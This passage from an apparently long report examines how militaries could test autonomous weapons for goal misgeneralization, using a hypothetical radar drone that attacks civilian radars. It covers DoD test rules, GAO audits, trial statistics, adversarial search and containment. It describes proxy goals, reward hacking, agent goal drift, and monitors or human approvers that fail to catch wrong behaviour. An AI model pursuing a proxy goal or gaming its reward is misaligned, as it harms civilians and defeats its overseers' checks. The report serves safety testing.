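A more relevant provision requires testers to define how much testing is enough. One measure the manual suggests is whether the data contain the same "feature interactions" as the operational environment. For the radar drone, the important interaction is between an emitter's type and its signal strength. Civilian radars would often be the strongest emitters near a city but almost never in the training scenes. A tester who compared the training scenes with the operational environment could notice this difference before flying the drone. The manual also lists combinatorial testing, which systematically tries combinations of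 inputs, as a possible method. Testing combinations of type and strength would produce a scene with a strong civilian radar even if nobody suspected a problem.

### Unintended tasks and emergent behaviour

Testers must measure how often a system performs its assigned tasks correctly and how often it "performed unintended tasks". The second count can distinguish between failures that a hit rate treats as the same. Suppose two drones each destroy the air-defence radar in 700 of 1,000 sorties over a city. In the remaining 300, the first drone gets lost and the second attacks the airport. Both have a hit rate of 70%, but only the second performed an unintended task 300 times. To get this count, testers need to record what a drone does after it fails to attack the right target, and the range needs to include other targets.

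The manual also requires testers to characterize emergent behaviour, which it defines as unexpected behaviour that is not explicitly programmed but arises from interactions between simple components. The drone's preference for strong signals is unexpected and unprogrammed, although it comes from training as much as from any interaction between components. A test team would probably record it anyway, because the manual separately requires them to document unexpected outcomes.

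Such behaviour is harder to find than to record. The manual mentions fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. It also warns that repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Testers could therefore train several drones on the same scenes and look for situations where they chose different targets. If some had learned to attack air-defence radars and others the strongest emitter, they would choose different targets beside the airport. The comparison would miss the problem if every drone had learned the same proxy goal, because they would all choose the same target.

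The manual's requirements continue after fielding. Programmes need a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's design or environment that may require more tests. Test organizations must help detect data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives, and support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. A sudden rise in civilian emitters could be a warning that the radar drone was operating in conditions its tests had not covered.

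### The exclusion of reinforcement learning

None of these procedures formally applies to the radar drone's policy, because the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" (paragraph 1.1.b). According to the manual's preceding paragraph, it focuses on supervised learning because testing procedures are most mature there. The department promises to update the manual when testing procedures for the excluded systems mature.

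It makes sense to treat the two methods differently. Testers can evaluate an image recognizer by withholding 10,000 labelled pictures from training and counting its correct answers. A policy's actions affect what it encounters next, so testers need a simulator or a test range that responds to it. They also may not know the correct action at each step. For example, if the radar drone turns away from its target, it could be lost or dodging a missile.

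But much of the manual does not depend on labelled pictures. Testers could withhold a set of simulated scenarios from the developers, make some unlike the training scenarios, and count attacks on the wrong targets. A programme office could do this now, though the manual does not require it.

The exclusion's effect on weapons that combine several learned components is also unclear. The radar drone's recognizer learned from labelled signals, so the manual covers it. The manual also requires testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the rest of the system, but does not specify how this requirement applies when another component uses reinforcement learning. A programme office that read the rules narrowly might test only the recognizer under the manual. Those tests could confirm that the drone correctly labels the airport's radar as civilian without checking whether the policy uses that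 label.

The exclusion was still in the department's published copy in April 2025. It is unclear whether the department has amended the manual since then.

### The general rules that still apply

The exclusion removes specific instructions on how to test a learned policy, but not the duty to test. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) sets general requirements for operational and live-fire testing of the systems the department acquires. An older instruction, 5000.89, governs developmental testing. The department still uses it, since in February 2026 it issued a manual under that instruction's authority, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

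Another instruction, 5000.61, requires the military to verify and validate the models and simulations it relies on, then accredit them for a particular use. If the radar drone's developers offered results from a simulator without airports, an official could refuse to accredit the simulator for judging the drone's operations near cities. Directive 3000.09 also requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons.

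Under these general rules, a test team still has to show that the drone works, but it no longer has to meet the manual's more specific requirements to withhold unfamiliar examples from the developers and count unintended tasks. Those requirements are among the most relevant to a proxy goal.

### What the guidebooks advise about rewards

The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025, two months after the manual. The guidebook lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning, so the department already considered the method relevant to weapons when it excluded reinforcement learning from the manual. The guidebook leaves a fuller discussion of the method to future editions but gives some advice.

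It recommends the reward function as the "natural metric" of a policy's performance, on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward function. This works for the radar drone only if testers choose the right scenes, because the drone's average reward would fall sharply near a city but stay high in scenes like those in training.

The guidebook's argument also doesn't account for metrics that are useful but impractical for training. Training may require scores for millions of simulated battles, but human experts, such as the Brazilian pilots who assessed Dantas and colleagues' simulated battles, can watch only a small number. Testers also need a measure independent of the reward in case the reward is wrong. For example, the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover would have scored extremely well on their own reward.

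Elsewhere, the guidebook calls detecting and diagnosing reward hacking a key function of developmental testing for reinforcement-learned models. Its example is an office that rewards employees for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy work. This is reward misspecification, and the guidebook recommends looking early for differences between the reward and mission success. That check would not help with the radar drone, whose reward is correct.

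### Unexpected behaviour and altered inputs

The guidebook's advice on worst-case performance is more relevant to goal misgeneralization. Testers often sample a range of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The guidebook warns that the performance of machine-learning models can change abruptly, so testers who make this assumption tend to overestimate how predictable the models are. The radar drone, for example, could switch targets when the airport's signal went from slightly weaker than the air-defence radar's to slightly stronger.

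To find such changes, the guidebook recommends adversarial searches, which use the result of each test to choose the next. If the drone hesitated between two emitters in one scene, the search might strengthen the civilian signal in the next. The search resembles the scene selector used in regret-based training and depends on the simulator in the same way, but it is used to find faults in a finished policy.

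Metamorphic testing, another of its suggestions, helps when testers do not know the right answer for every situation. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect, or no effect, and check the result. For the radar drone, they could swap two emitters' signal strengths and see whether the drone changes its target. This test would take few trials, but testers would first have to decide that signal strength was worth changing. They would also have to account for legitimate effects of the swap. A much weaker signal might make the air-defence radar harder to find, for example, so the drone could change targets because of a sensor limit instead of a wrong goal.

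### The limits of simulation

Live tests cannot cover every situation a learned system may meet, so the guidebook recommends simulation for dangerous conditions and for the very large number of cases that testers could never reproduce on a range. Simulation can reveal rare behaviour that live tests would miss, but the guidebook describes several problems with relying on it.

The most realistic simulations run the weapon's actual software in real time on realistic sensor data. To use them, the government must buy the necessary rights to the software and keep people who can work with it as it changes. Simplified simulations are cheaper but may miss important failures. A simulator can also leave out features of the real environment, and a model may react to details that people would consider irrelevant.

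Engineers can compare a simulator with live tests, but those tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. According to the guidebook, available methods cannot validate a simulator for conditions that lack live data and in which the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, meaning small changes can have disproportionate effects. A close match between simulated and real flights over desert would therefore be little evidence of how the radar drone would behave near a city. When the department published the guidebook, it had no published standards for validating machine-learning models themselves.

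### Monitoring an autonomous system

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September 2025. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, but not decision aids that only advise people. It would therefore apply to a drone controlled by a learned policy, but not to a planning aid that suggested which radars to attack.

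The guidebook warns that black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily examine, lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". One response it recommends is run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor takes control if the system is about to do something unsafe. The X-62A's safety trip system worked in a similar way. Such monitors let testers try risky situations with less danger of losing the aircraft.

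The guidebook acknowledges that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time are difficult. A monitor can easily enforce a minimum altitude because it only needs the aircraft's height. To stop attacks on civilian radars, it would need reliable information about which radars are civilian. If the monitor used the drone's own recognizer, a single misclassification could affect both the policy and the monitor.

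The guidebook also recommends a test interface that lets engineers alter sensor readings, inject faults and create unusual scenarios. Such an interface would make it easier to swap the signal strengths of two emitters. The guidebook suggests recording a system's internal decision process too, but notes that resources for doing this in autonomous systems are lacking.

This advice is more useful for learned policies than the manual's exclusion might suggest, but it is not mandatory. The autonomous-systems guidebook is, in its own words, "not a directive", and according to GAO, testing guidance is generally optional while official policy is mandatory. A programme office that never swapped the signals would not break a rule just by ignoring the guidebook.

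### Britain's directive

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the American manual took effect. Unlike the two American guidebooks, its first part is a directive. It concentrates on governance, including managing ethical risks and appointing senior officers responsible for AI.

The two approaches address different weaknesses. A test manual sets out what evidence engineers should collect, and a responsible officer can ask for more or refuse to accept a risk. Even a good test plan has little effect if no official has the authority to insist on it.

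### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The American test office has lost much of its capacity since it issued the manual. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order reduced the office's authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. The number of authorized posts later rose to 45.

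GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit behind that article, gives figures for individual parts of the office:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The remaining posts were in the front office or had no assigned area. GAO's full breakdown totals 89 posts for May 2025 instead of 126, possibly because it leaves out directorates that the reorganization eliminated. Cyber assessment recovered most of its posts, but air and land warfare did not.

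According to Defense News, one of the eliminated directorates handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The test office is responsible for the manual, so losing this expertise could delay an update on reinforcement learning, although other staff may have taken over the work. In interviews, GAO also found gaps in electronic warfare expertise. An overseer who knew little about radar might not ask which civilian emitters were on the radar drone's test range.

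The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, cancellations and mergers. The office removed others because it decided that its oversight was no longer necessary.

Coverage was particularly low for the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway that lets programmes skip some traditional steps to field weapons faster. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of them. Staff warned GAO that the services could use rapid pathways to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires. A service that wanted to field a learned drone quickly would have a reason to choose one of these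 pathways.

The services' own test organizations can still test a weapon that is off the list, but the independent office is less likely to notice when those tests leave out an important condition. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the staff cuts limit "the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts. It also found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

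### AI projects that departed from guidelines

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined whether the department follows its own guidelines for responsible AI, which encourage verification and continuous monitoring. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, ranging from target recognition to software agents.

GAO surveyed officials from 10 projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks of using the system in operations.

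These answers come from a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines, which are not binding rules. The survey does not show how many projects used reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the risk of goal misgeneralization. But the answers on monitoring are concerning for any system that could behave differently when its environment changes.

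The department authorized ten posts in 2023 for the division that helps projects follow these guidelines, but had filled only three by February 2026. GAO recommended that the department address its responsible-AI staffing needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that deals with such issues. The department agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October.

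### The case for moving faster

Hegseth defends these changes by arguing that slow procurement is itself dangerous. Defense News reports that he said, when announcing wider procurement reforms in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The department also expected the test-office cuts to save $300 million a year.

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 makes a similar argument. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" could mean AI systems that do not pursue their intended goals, or it could mean disagreement between offices. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth made nearly the same remark immediately after criticizing slow committees and staffing processes, which supports the second reading.

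Either way, the strategy could affect testing. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive non-statutory requirements that slow AI delivery. The board could not waive the Director's statutory duty to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but it might be able to waive more detailed departmental requirements, such as those in the manual. A future update covering reinforcement learning would therefore provide limited protection if programmes could easily get exemptions.

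GAO's December 2025 report partly supports the department's complaint about speed. GAO notes that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities. People often blame testing for delays because it reveals faults that programmes should have found earlier. GAO proposes involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly as the design develops and getting regular feedback from users. Rapid-fielding programmes particularly need these practices, but GAO found that the policies for the middle tier largely did not reflect them.

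The report made 13 recommendations for changing test policies. The department agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. It rejected one, which GAO describes as a recommendation to the Navy about agreements for getting feedback from end users.

Involving testers early would help with the radar drone because they, like reviewers, could ask for airport scenes while these were still easy to add. This makes Hegseth's argument for accepting more procurement risk less persuasive here. Skipping the airport test might get the drone to the force sooner, but an operational unit would be left to discover that the drone had learned the wrong goal.

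## Whether tests can expose a wrong goal

A test can expose the radar drone's wrong goal only if it includes a scene where that goal and the intended goal lead to different choices of target. The 200 random trials imagined for its weapons review would probably include no such scene.

### How many trials it takes

If a share p of the test scenes are distinguishing, the chance that n random trials include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the training mix, p is 0.001.

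| Share of distinguishing scenes | Chance that 200 trials include none | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 10% | Almost zero | 29 |
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |

If testers build half the scenes to separate the two goals, five trials are therefore as likely to expose the wrong goal as about 3,000 would otherwise be. A drone that followed the strongest signal only half the time would fail in a quarter of these trials, so testers would need 11 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

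One wrong strike could still be an accident. Suppose a drone with the intended goal hits the wrong target in 0.5% of its attacks. It would have about a 0.1% chance of doing so at least twice in ten distinguishing scenes, so two strikes on the airport would be strong evidence of a systematic fault. Testers would then have to check the recognizer's labels to find out whether the fault was in the policy.

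Test reports often give an upper limit on the failure rate instead. If a system fails in 5% of trials, the chance that it passes 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Testers who see 59 passes can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%, but only for conditions like those in the trials. The radar drone fails in 0.1% of trials drawn from its training mix, so it would pass 59 of them in a row about 94% of the time, and the 5% limit would be correct for that mix. Near a city where 30% of scenes had a stronger civilian emitter, the drone would fail in 30% of sorties.

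### Scenes built around suspected proxies

The most direct test is a scene in which the cues that accompanied the right target in training belong to something else. Researchers found most of the laboratory cases of goal misgeneralization this way. One scene can check several cues at once. If the airport's radar is the strongest, nearest and highest emitter, a drone that follows any of these cues will attack it. Testers can then restore the cues to the air-defence radar one at a time to find out which one the drone follows.

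Someone has to think of the cues before a test can include them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends a structured method called system-theoretic process analysis to look for hazards. A team lists the losses it wants to avoid and maps which parts of the system control which others. For each control action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the action occurred, failed to occur, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long or too briefly. It then works out what could cause each harmful case.

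One team did this before flight-testing an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The guidebook's examples concern flight control and handovers between human and machine, not the choice of targets. A team applying the same analysis to the radar drone would ask what could make it attack something other than an air-defence radar, and might answer "signal strength" if it knew about proxy goals. The guidebook warns that results vary widely with the team's expertise.

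A drone can also pass a distinguishing scene for the wrong reason. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition requires only that some policy pursuing the proxy goal does badly there, so another policy with the same goal might do well. Suppose the airport's radar signal is strongest at launch, but the drone's route takes it past the air-defence radar, whose signal then becomes stronger. The drone switches targets and destroys the right one. Testers who recorded only the hit would think the drone had recognized an air-defence radar.

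The same study shows why one kind of distinguishing scene may not be enough. The researchers moved the cheese to 122 positions in a maze while keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. Some agents reached the cheese only in part of the maze, and better training enlarged that part. A tester who tried only a position near the training corner could have passed an agent that failed farther away. A tester of the drone would therefore need to vary how much stronger the airport's signal is, how far apart the radars are and which one the drone detects first.

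Even a careful test of this kind misses cues that nobody listed. For example, the drone might follow a detail of how the simulator generates radar pulses, which an engineer would not think of as a property of the target.

### Searching for scenes nobody thought of

Automated search, in which the result of each simulated test determines the next, can reduce this dependence on guesswork. Some tools look for results far from the average, while others look for abrupt changes in behaviour. The Department of Defense's guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions, so testers cannot try them all.

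Search is very efficient once it varies the parameter that changes the drone's choice of target. If the drone attacks the airport at one signal strength and the battery at another, the program can test the midpoint, then repeat with the half of the range where the switch occurs. Ten trials narrow the switching point to about a thousandth of the original range. But the program must be able to change the strength of civilian emitters, and the guidebook notes that the method requires sufficiently representative models and simulations.

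A search for low rewards would also return every mission with no target within range, so testers might have to sort through thousands of these to find one attack on an airport. They would do better to search for strikes on anything other than an air-defence radar. Such strikes are easy to count in a simulator, and counting them requires no theory about the drone's goal.

Testers can also use an adversary, either a human team or a second learned policy that earns reward when the drone fails. The adversary might find decoys that the designers never considered. But it might simply learn to shoot the drone down, which would reveal nothing about the drone's goal. Limiting the adversary to moving and switching emitters would keep the test focused on that goal. The guidebook cautions that assumptions about how an adversary behaves may not match real threats. Engineers also easily overlook simple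 tricks, as eight Marines showed with a cardboard box and some branches.

### Using regret to find bad scenes

Regret is a better score than reward because it doesn't penalize a policy for failing impossible missions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to choose training scenes, but testers could run the same search on a finished policy with learning switched off. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a military system, so the search's value for testing is inferred from the training results.

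Those results are encouraging about the search itself, because in nearly every case the programs chose distinguishing mazes more often than random sampling would have, even though they were not given the proxy goal. One version sampled mazes from the training mix, estimated the agent's regret in each and stored those with the highest. Another also made random changes to the stored mazes and kept the changed copies that produced high regret.

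The search failed when distinguishing mazes were very rare, because a program that only sampled mazes might not find one to store. Editing did not help when the random changes could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, the researchers allowed changes that could create distinguishing mazes, and the method then prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mix contained none. For the radar drone, the program would need to be able to add an airport to a scene, not just move the hills.

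The remaining problem was poor estimates of regret, which can make the airport scene look harmless if the drone has never done better there. Testers can have an expert, a hand-written attack routine or a separately trained policy fly the same scene, though this may take too many resources during training. If any of these destroys the air-defence radar, the best possible score is at least 1, so the drone's score of 0 means a regret of at least 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a separate policy for this purpose. That policy must not share the drone's proxy goal, so it should not be trained on the same scenes.

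### Measuring how performance changes

Some methods measure how well a policy holds up when conditions change, without searching for particular scenes. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. Testers run two copies of a trained agent in a simulator with the same random settings, so that both behave identically. Halfway through, they change the conditions for one copy. Any later difference in reward is due to the change, and the sum of these differences is the change's total effect on reward.

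If testers moved one copy of the radar drone to the city after 50 sorties, its average reward would fall from 0.999 to 0.7, so it would earn about 15 less than the other copy over the next 50 sorties. This result would clearly show that the drone should not fly in the city but, like a hit rate, would not distinguish a drone that attacked the airport from one that got lost.

When testers cannot control when conditions change, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting future rewards from the recent trend, because two agents with the same average reward can differ in whether their rewards are rising or falling. Their method assumes that conditions will change and does not try to detect the change, so a military force would have to decide for itself that testing in a city was worthwhile.

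Another group of methods looks for suspicious patterns in an agent's rewards and actions. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces six automatic detectors and tests them on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled. The detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes with reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

These detectors would probably miss the radar drone. Two of them raise an alarm when the reward diverges from a separate measure of what the designers wanted. The drone's reward is correct, so the reward and the measure fall together when it attacks the airport. A third learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones. The drone approaches an airport with the same manoeuvres it uses against a battery, so its actions could look normal. The detectors were designed for faulty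 rewards, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well they would detect goal misgeneralization.

### Predicting the goal from training

In principle, testers could predict a proxy goal before running any tests. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* did this for maze agents with good accuracy, using only the list of objects each agent had learned to reach. The method also measures how similar different features are from the agents' point of view, since training on one feature sometimes changed how much they valued another. For a weapon, testers could use such a measure to identify which civilian objects a policy was likely to treat as targets.

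Brown and Young tuned their method on 298 agents whose preferences they had already measured, but a weapons programme might train only a few versions of a policy, each with a different simulator or reward. It could train hundreds of small copies to get a comparable set, but nobody has shown that small copies learn the same proxies as the full system. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A drone that attacked strong signals only when they came from high ground would break this assumption.

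Testers can still use a prediction to identify possible wrong goals to test for. If the method predicted that a policy valued signal strength more than radar type, testers could confirm or refute this with a few airport scenes. They would have little reason to skip those scenes even if the method predicted no problem.

### Looking inside the network

If engineers could read a policy directly, they might find its goal without any trials. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explores this with policies in the form of decision trees, which choose each action through a short series of yes-or-no questions. In its case study, an agent trains in a small grid world where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves, and is then tested with both moved. A person can read the tree to check whether its questions refer to the goal or only to the agent's position.

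A decision tree for the radar drone might check whether emitter 2 is stronger than emitter 1 but never check radar type. A reviewer could see the fault in a minute. However, the published example is tiny, and a tree that handled evasion, navigation and dozens of emitters could be too large for anyone to follow. Engineers might use a readable tree only for choosing targets and a neural network for flying. That would make the system somewhat less flexible but let people inspect its most dangerous decision.

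Inspecting an ordinary neural network is harder. Researchers have found parts of a maze agent's network that tracked the cheese, but they already knew what to look for. The internal records that the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends could show that the correct label reached the drone's policy, but the guidebook says such records may not make AI components understandable. Inspection is currently more useful for explaining a failure testers have already seen than for ruling out failures.

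### Monitoring and retraining

The guidebook also recommends continuing to test after a force accepts a system, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are rare. It suggests regular exercises in realistic scenarios, teams that try to make the fielded system fail, and continuous collection of performance data.

Waiting for failures is a poor way to discover a proxy goal. If a force flew the radar drone 100 times a month in open country, it would meet a scene that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal about once every ten months, and it would learn about the problem by destroying a civilian radar. Near a city, it would learn sooner but do more harm. It is better to record the signals from ordinary sorties and use them to build new simulated scenes. For example, engineers could add a strong airport radar to a recording and see which emitter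 the policy would choose.

A test result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested, because retraining can change the policy's goal. Brown and Young found that agents trained on a wider variety of features went on to pursue more kinds of objects. A drone retrained for one new threat after another might therefore attack a wider range of emitters than its developers intended at any single stage of training. Some systems may also keep learning in the field. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change that people might barely notice until the vehicle had to cross brown ground. It also warns that a system that keeps learning can lose nearly all its original training.

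Programmes can partly address this by keeping a set of scenes in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and running them after every update. This takes little effort in a simulator. But if engineers retrain the drone on the airport scenes until it passes, it may learn only to avoid airports and still attack a strong weather radar elsewhere. Testers would therefore need to hide some kinds of civilian emitter from the engineers.

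### Testing agents in command and control

Wrong goals are harder to test for in planning systems built on language models, because the right answer is often a matter of judgment. In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. In August, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* what rigorous testing could mean in practice.

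They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then compared the assumptions behind these practices with how AI agents work. Their study reports no experiments. It also leaves out classical machine learning, so it would not cover the radar drone.

An agent that breaks a broad order into smaller tasks and revises them as the situation changes may gradually depart from what the commander wanted. Richard and colleagues call this goal drift, and it contradicts the common assumption that a system's objective stays fixed. Unlike goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns a proxy goal in training, goal drift can arise during use, but a tester might see the same behaviour in either case. In one of their scenarios, an agent reorders the priorities of several headquarters, and its output looks the same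 whether it is responding correctly to new intelligence or has misread the commander's intent. They conclude that testers have no settled criterion for telling the two apart.

The radar drone example suggests that testers could partly address this problem by changing one thing at a time. They could give a planning agent the same intelligence with two different statements of the commander's intent. If the agent's priorities stayed the same when they ought to change, it would not be following the intent. Testers would need to repeat each version many times, since these agents often give different answers to identical inputs. They would also need officers to agree in advance on how the priorities should change.

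Checking each step of an agent's work is not a substitute for such a test, because every step in a plan to attack the wrong target can be sound. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for automatic step-by-step evaluators comes mainly from mathematics, where each step can be checked locally. That evidence does not establish that the evaluators would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Developers also use language models to judge records of other agents' work, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

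Instead of certifying an agent in general, Richard and colleagues propose narrower claims that testers could support:

- The agent is trusted only for a stated role and set of conditions.
- Testers judge the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.
- Testers measure how much the agent's behaviour normally varies between runs, so that they can recognize an unusual change.

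They also want each approval to have conditions under which it expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. One of their monitoring suggestions is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded version receives. If the two start to disagree, the fielded version has changed.

Comparing a system with a frozen copy of itself would catch drift but not a goal that was wrong from the start. A frozen copy of the radar drone would attack the airport too, and the perfect agreement might look reassuring. For proxy goals, the proposal's main strength is that it requires a stated set of conditions, which forces somebody to write down the limits of the evidence. Richard and colleagues do not say how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new approval.

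### The case for containment

Engineers could respond to these difficulties by limiting what the weapon can do instead of searching for the wrong goal. Armed forces already use dangerous things they do not fully understand, and a weapon that cannot reach an airport cannot destroy one, whatever goal it has learned. A major advantage of this approach is that it also covers proxies nobody has thought of. The limits still apply after retraining, as long as they are outside the learned policy.

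A force can limit an autonomous system in four main ways. It can approve the system for a narrow mission. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends this, calling it task-based certification, and suggests withholding approval for tasks in which the system has not proved trustworthy. The force can also restrict the area in which the system operates. It can enforce other limits through a separate monitor, a method called run-time assurance, which the guidebook says works with an algorithm of any complexity. Finally, it can have a person approve each attack.

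These measures differ greatly in how well they would contain the radar drone. Suppose its recognizer mislabels 5% of civilian radars as air-defence radars and 5% of air-defence radars as civilian. The expected results for 1,000 sorties would be:

| Safeguard | Attacks on civilian radars | Attacks on air-defence radars |
|---|---|---|
| None, near a city | 300 | 700 |
| Flight-safety monitor, near a city | 300 | 700 |
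| Ban on attacking radars labelled civilian, near a city | 15 | 665 |
| Restriction to open country | 1 | 999 |

The flight-safety monitor makes no difference, because it checks altitude, speed and distance to obstacles, and the drone stays well within those limits all the way to the airport. Such a monitor protects against capability failures, but this drone is flying competently.

A ban on attacking radars labelled civilian works much better, even though it relies on the drone's own recognizer. In this failure, the recognizer is usually right but the policy does not act on its labels, so a rule can enforce what the policy failed to learn. The rule would stop 285 of the 300 wrong attacks, but also 35 of the 700 right ones. It works only if the drone produces a separate label for each radar. An enemy could exploit it by making an air-defence radar transmit like a civilian one.

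Restricting the drone to open country reduces wrong attacks the most, because it keeps the drone in conditions where its proxy goal nearly always picks the right target. The figure of one wrong attack in 1,000 holds only if the permitted area resembles the training scenes. The monitor would have to know the drone's position even when the enemy was jamming satellite navigation. It would also have to check the target's position, since a drone inside the boundary could fire at something outside it. An enemy who learned of the restriction could move its batteries closer to cities.

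Narrow missions also tend to widen. The guidebook describes how crews began using the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, against moving vehicles. This worked because people were still choosing the targets. A force that ran short of other weapons might similarly send the radar drone to a city, and the drone would not detect that it was outside its approved use. Carmakers face an easier version of the problem when they declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a self-driving car is designed. Richard and colleagues warn that military operations are harder to describe in advance, partly because an opponent is trying to change them.

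### Whether human approval would catch it

Human approval could stop every wrong attack in the table if the operator had an independent map of civilian radars, enough time and the habit of checking. The habit is the hardest to maintain because, in open country, only one in 1,000 of the drone's proposed targets would be wrong. By the time the force moved the drone to a city, the operator would have come to see checking as a waste of time.

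Richard and colleagues describe how officers can come to approve proposals without checking them when a system continually proposes new tasks for military units. The system's speed, rather than the number of staff, determines how many proposals each officer must review, and officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. A high approval rate could mean either that the system is reliable or that officers have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a proposal and why.

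A force could also test the operators by occasionally inserting a civilian radar among the simulated proposals during training and measuring how many operators noticed. If they caught 80% near the city, requiring their approval would by itself reduce the wrong attacks from 300 to 60. Adding the ban on radars labelled civilian would leave 3 if the two safeguards failed independently. They might not, because an operator who saw the drone's label would be most likely to approve a civilian radar when the recognizer had labelled it as air defence, and the ban would fail in the same cases. Up to 15 wrong attacks could then get through. An operator with a separate source of information would provide much more protection than one who saw only what the drone reported.

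Containment also leaves the drone unable to do its job whenever the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Near the city, a perfect safeguard would prevent all 300 attacks on civilian radars, but on those sorties the drone would still not attack the air-defence radars. An enemy could protect a battery by placing a louder transmitter nearby. The safeguard would stop the drone from attacking the transmitter, but the battery would survive, and the force would lose the aircraft that were relying on the drone to clear their way. To prevent that, the force would still have to find the wrong goal and train the drone out of it.
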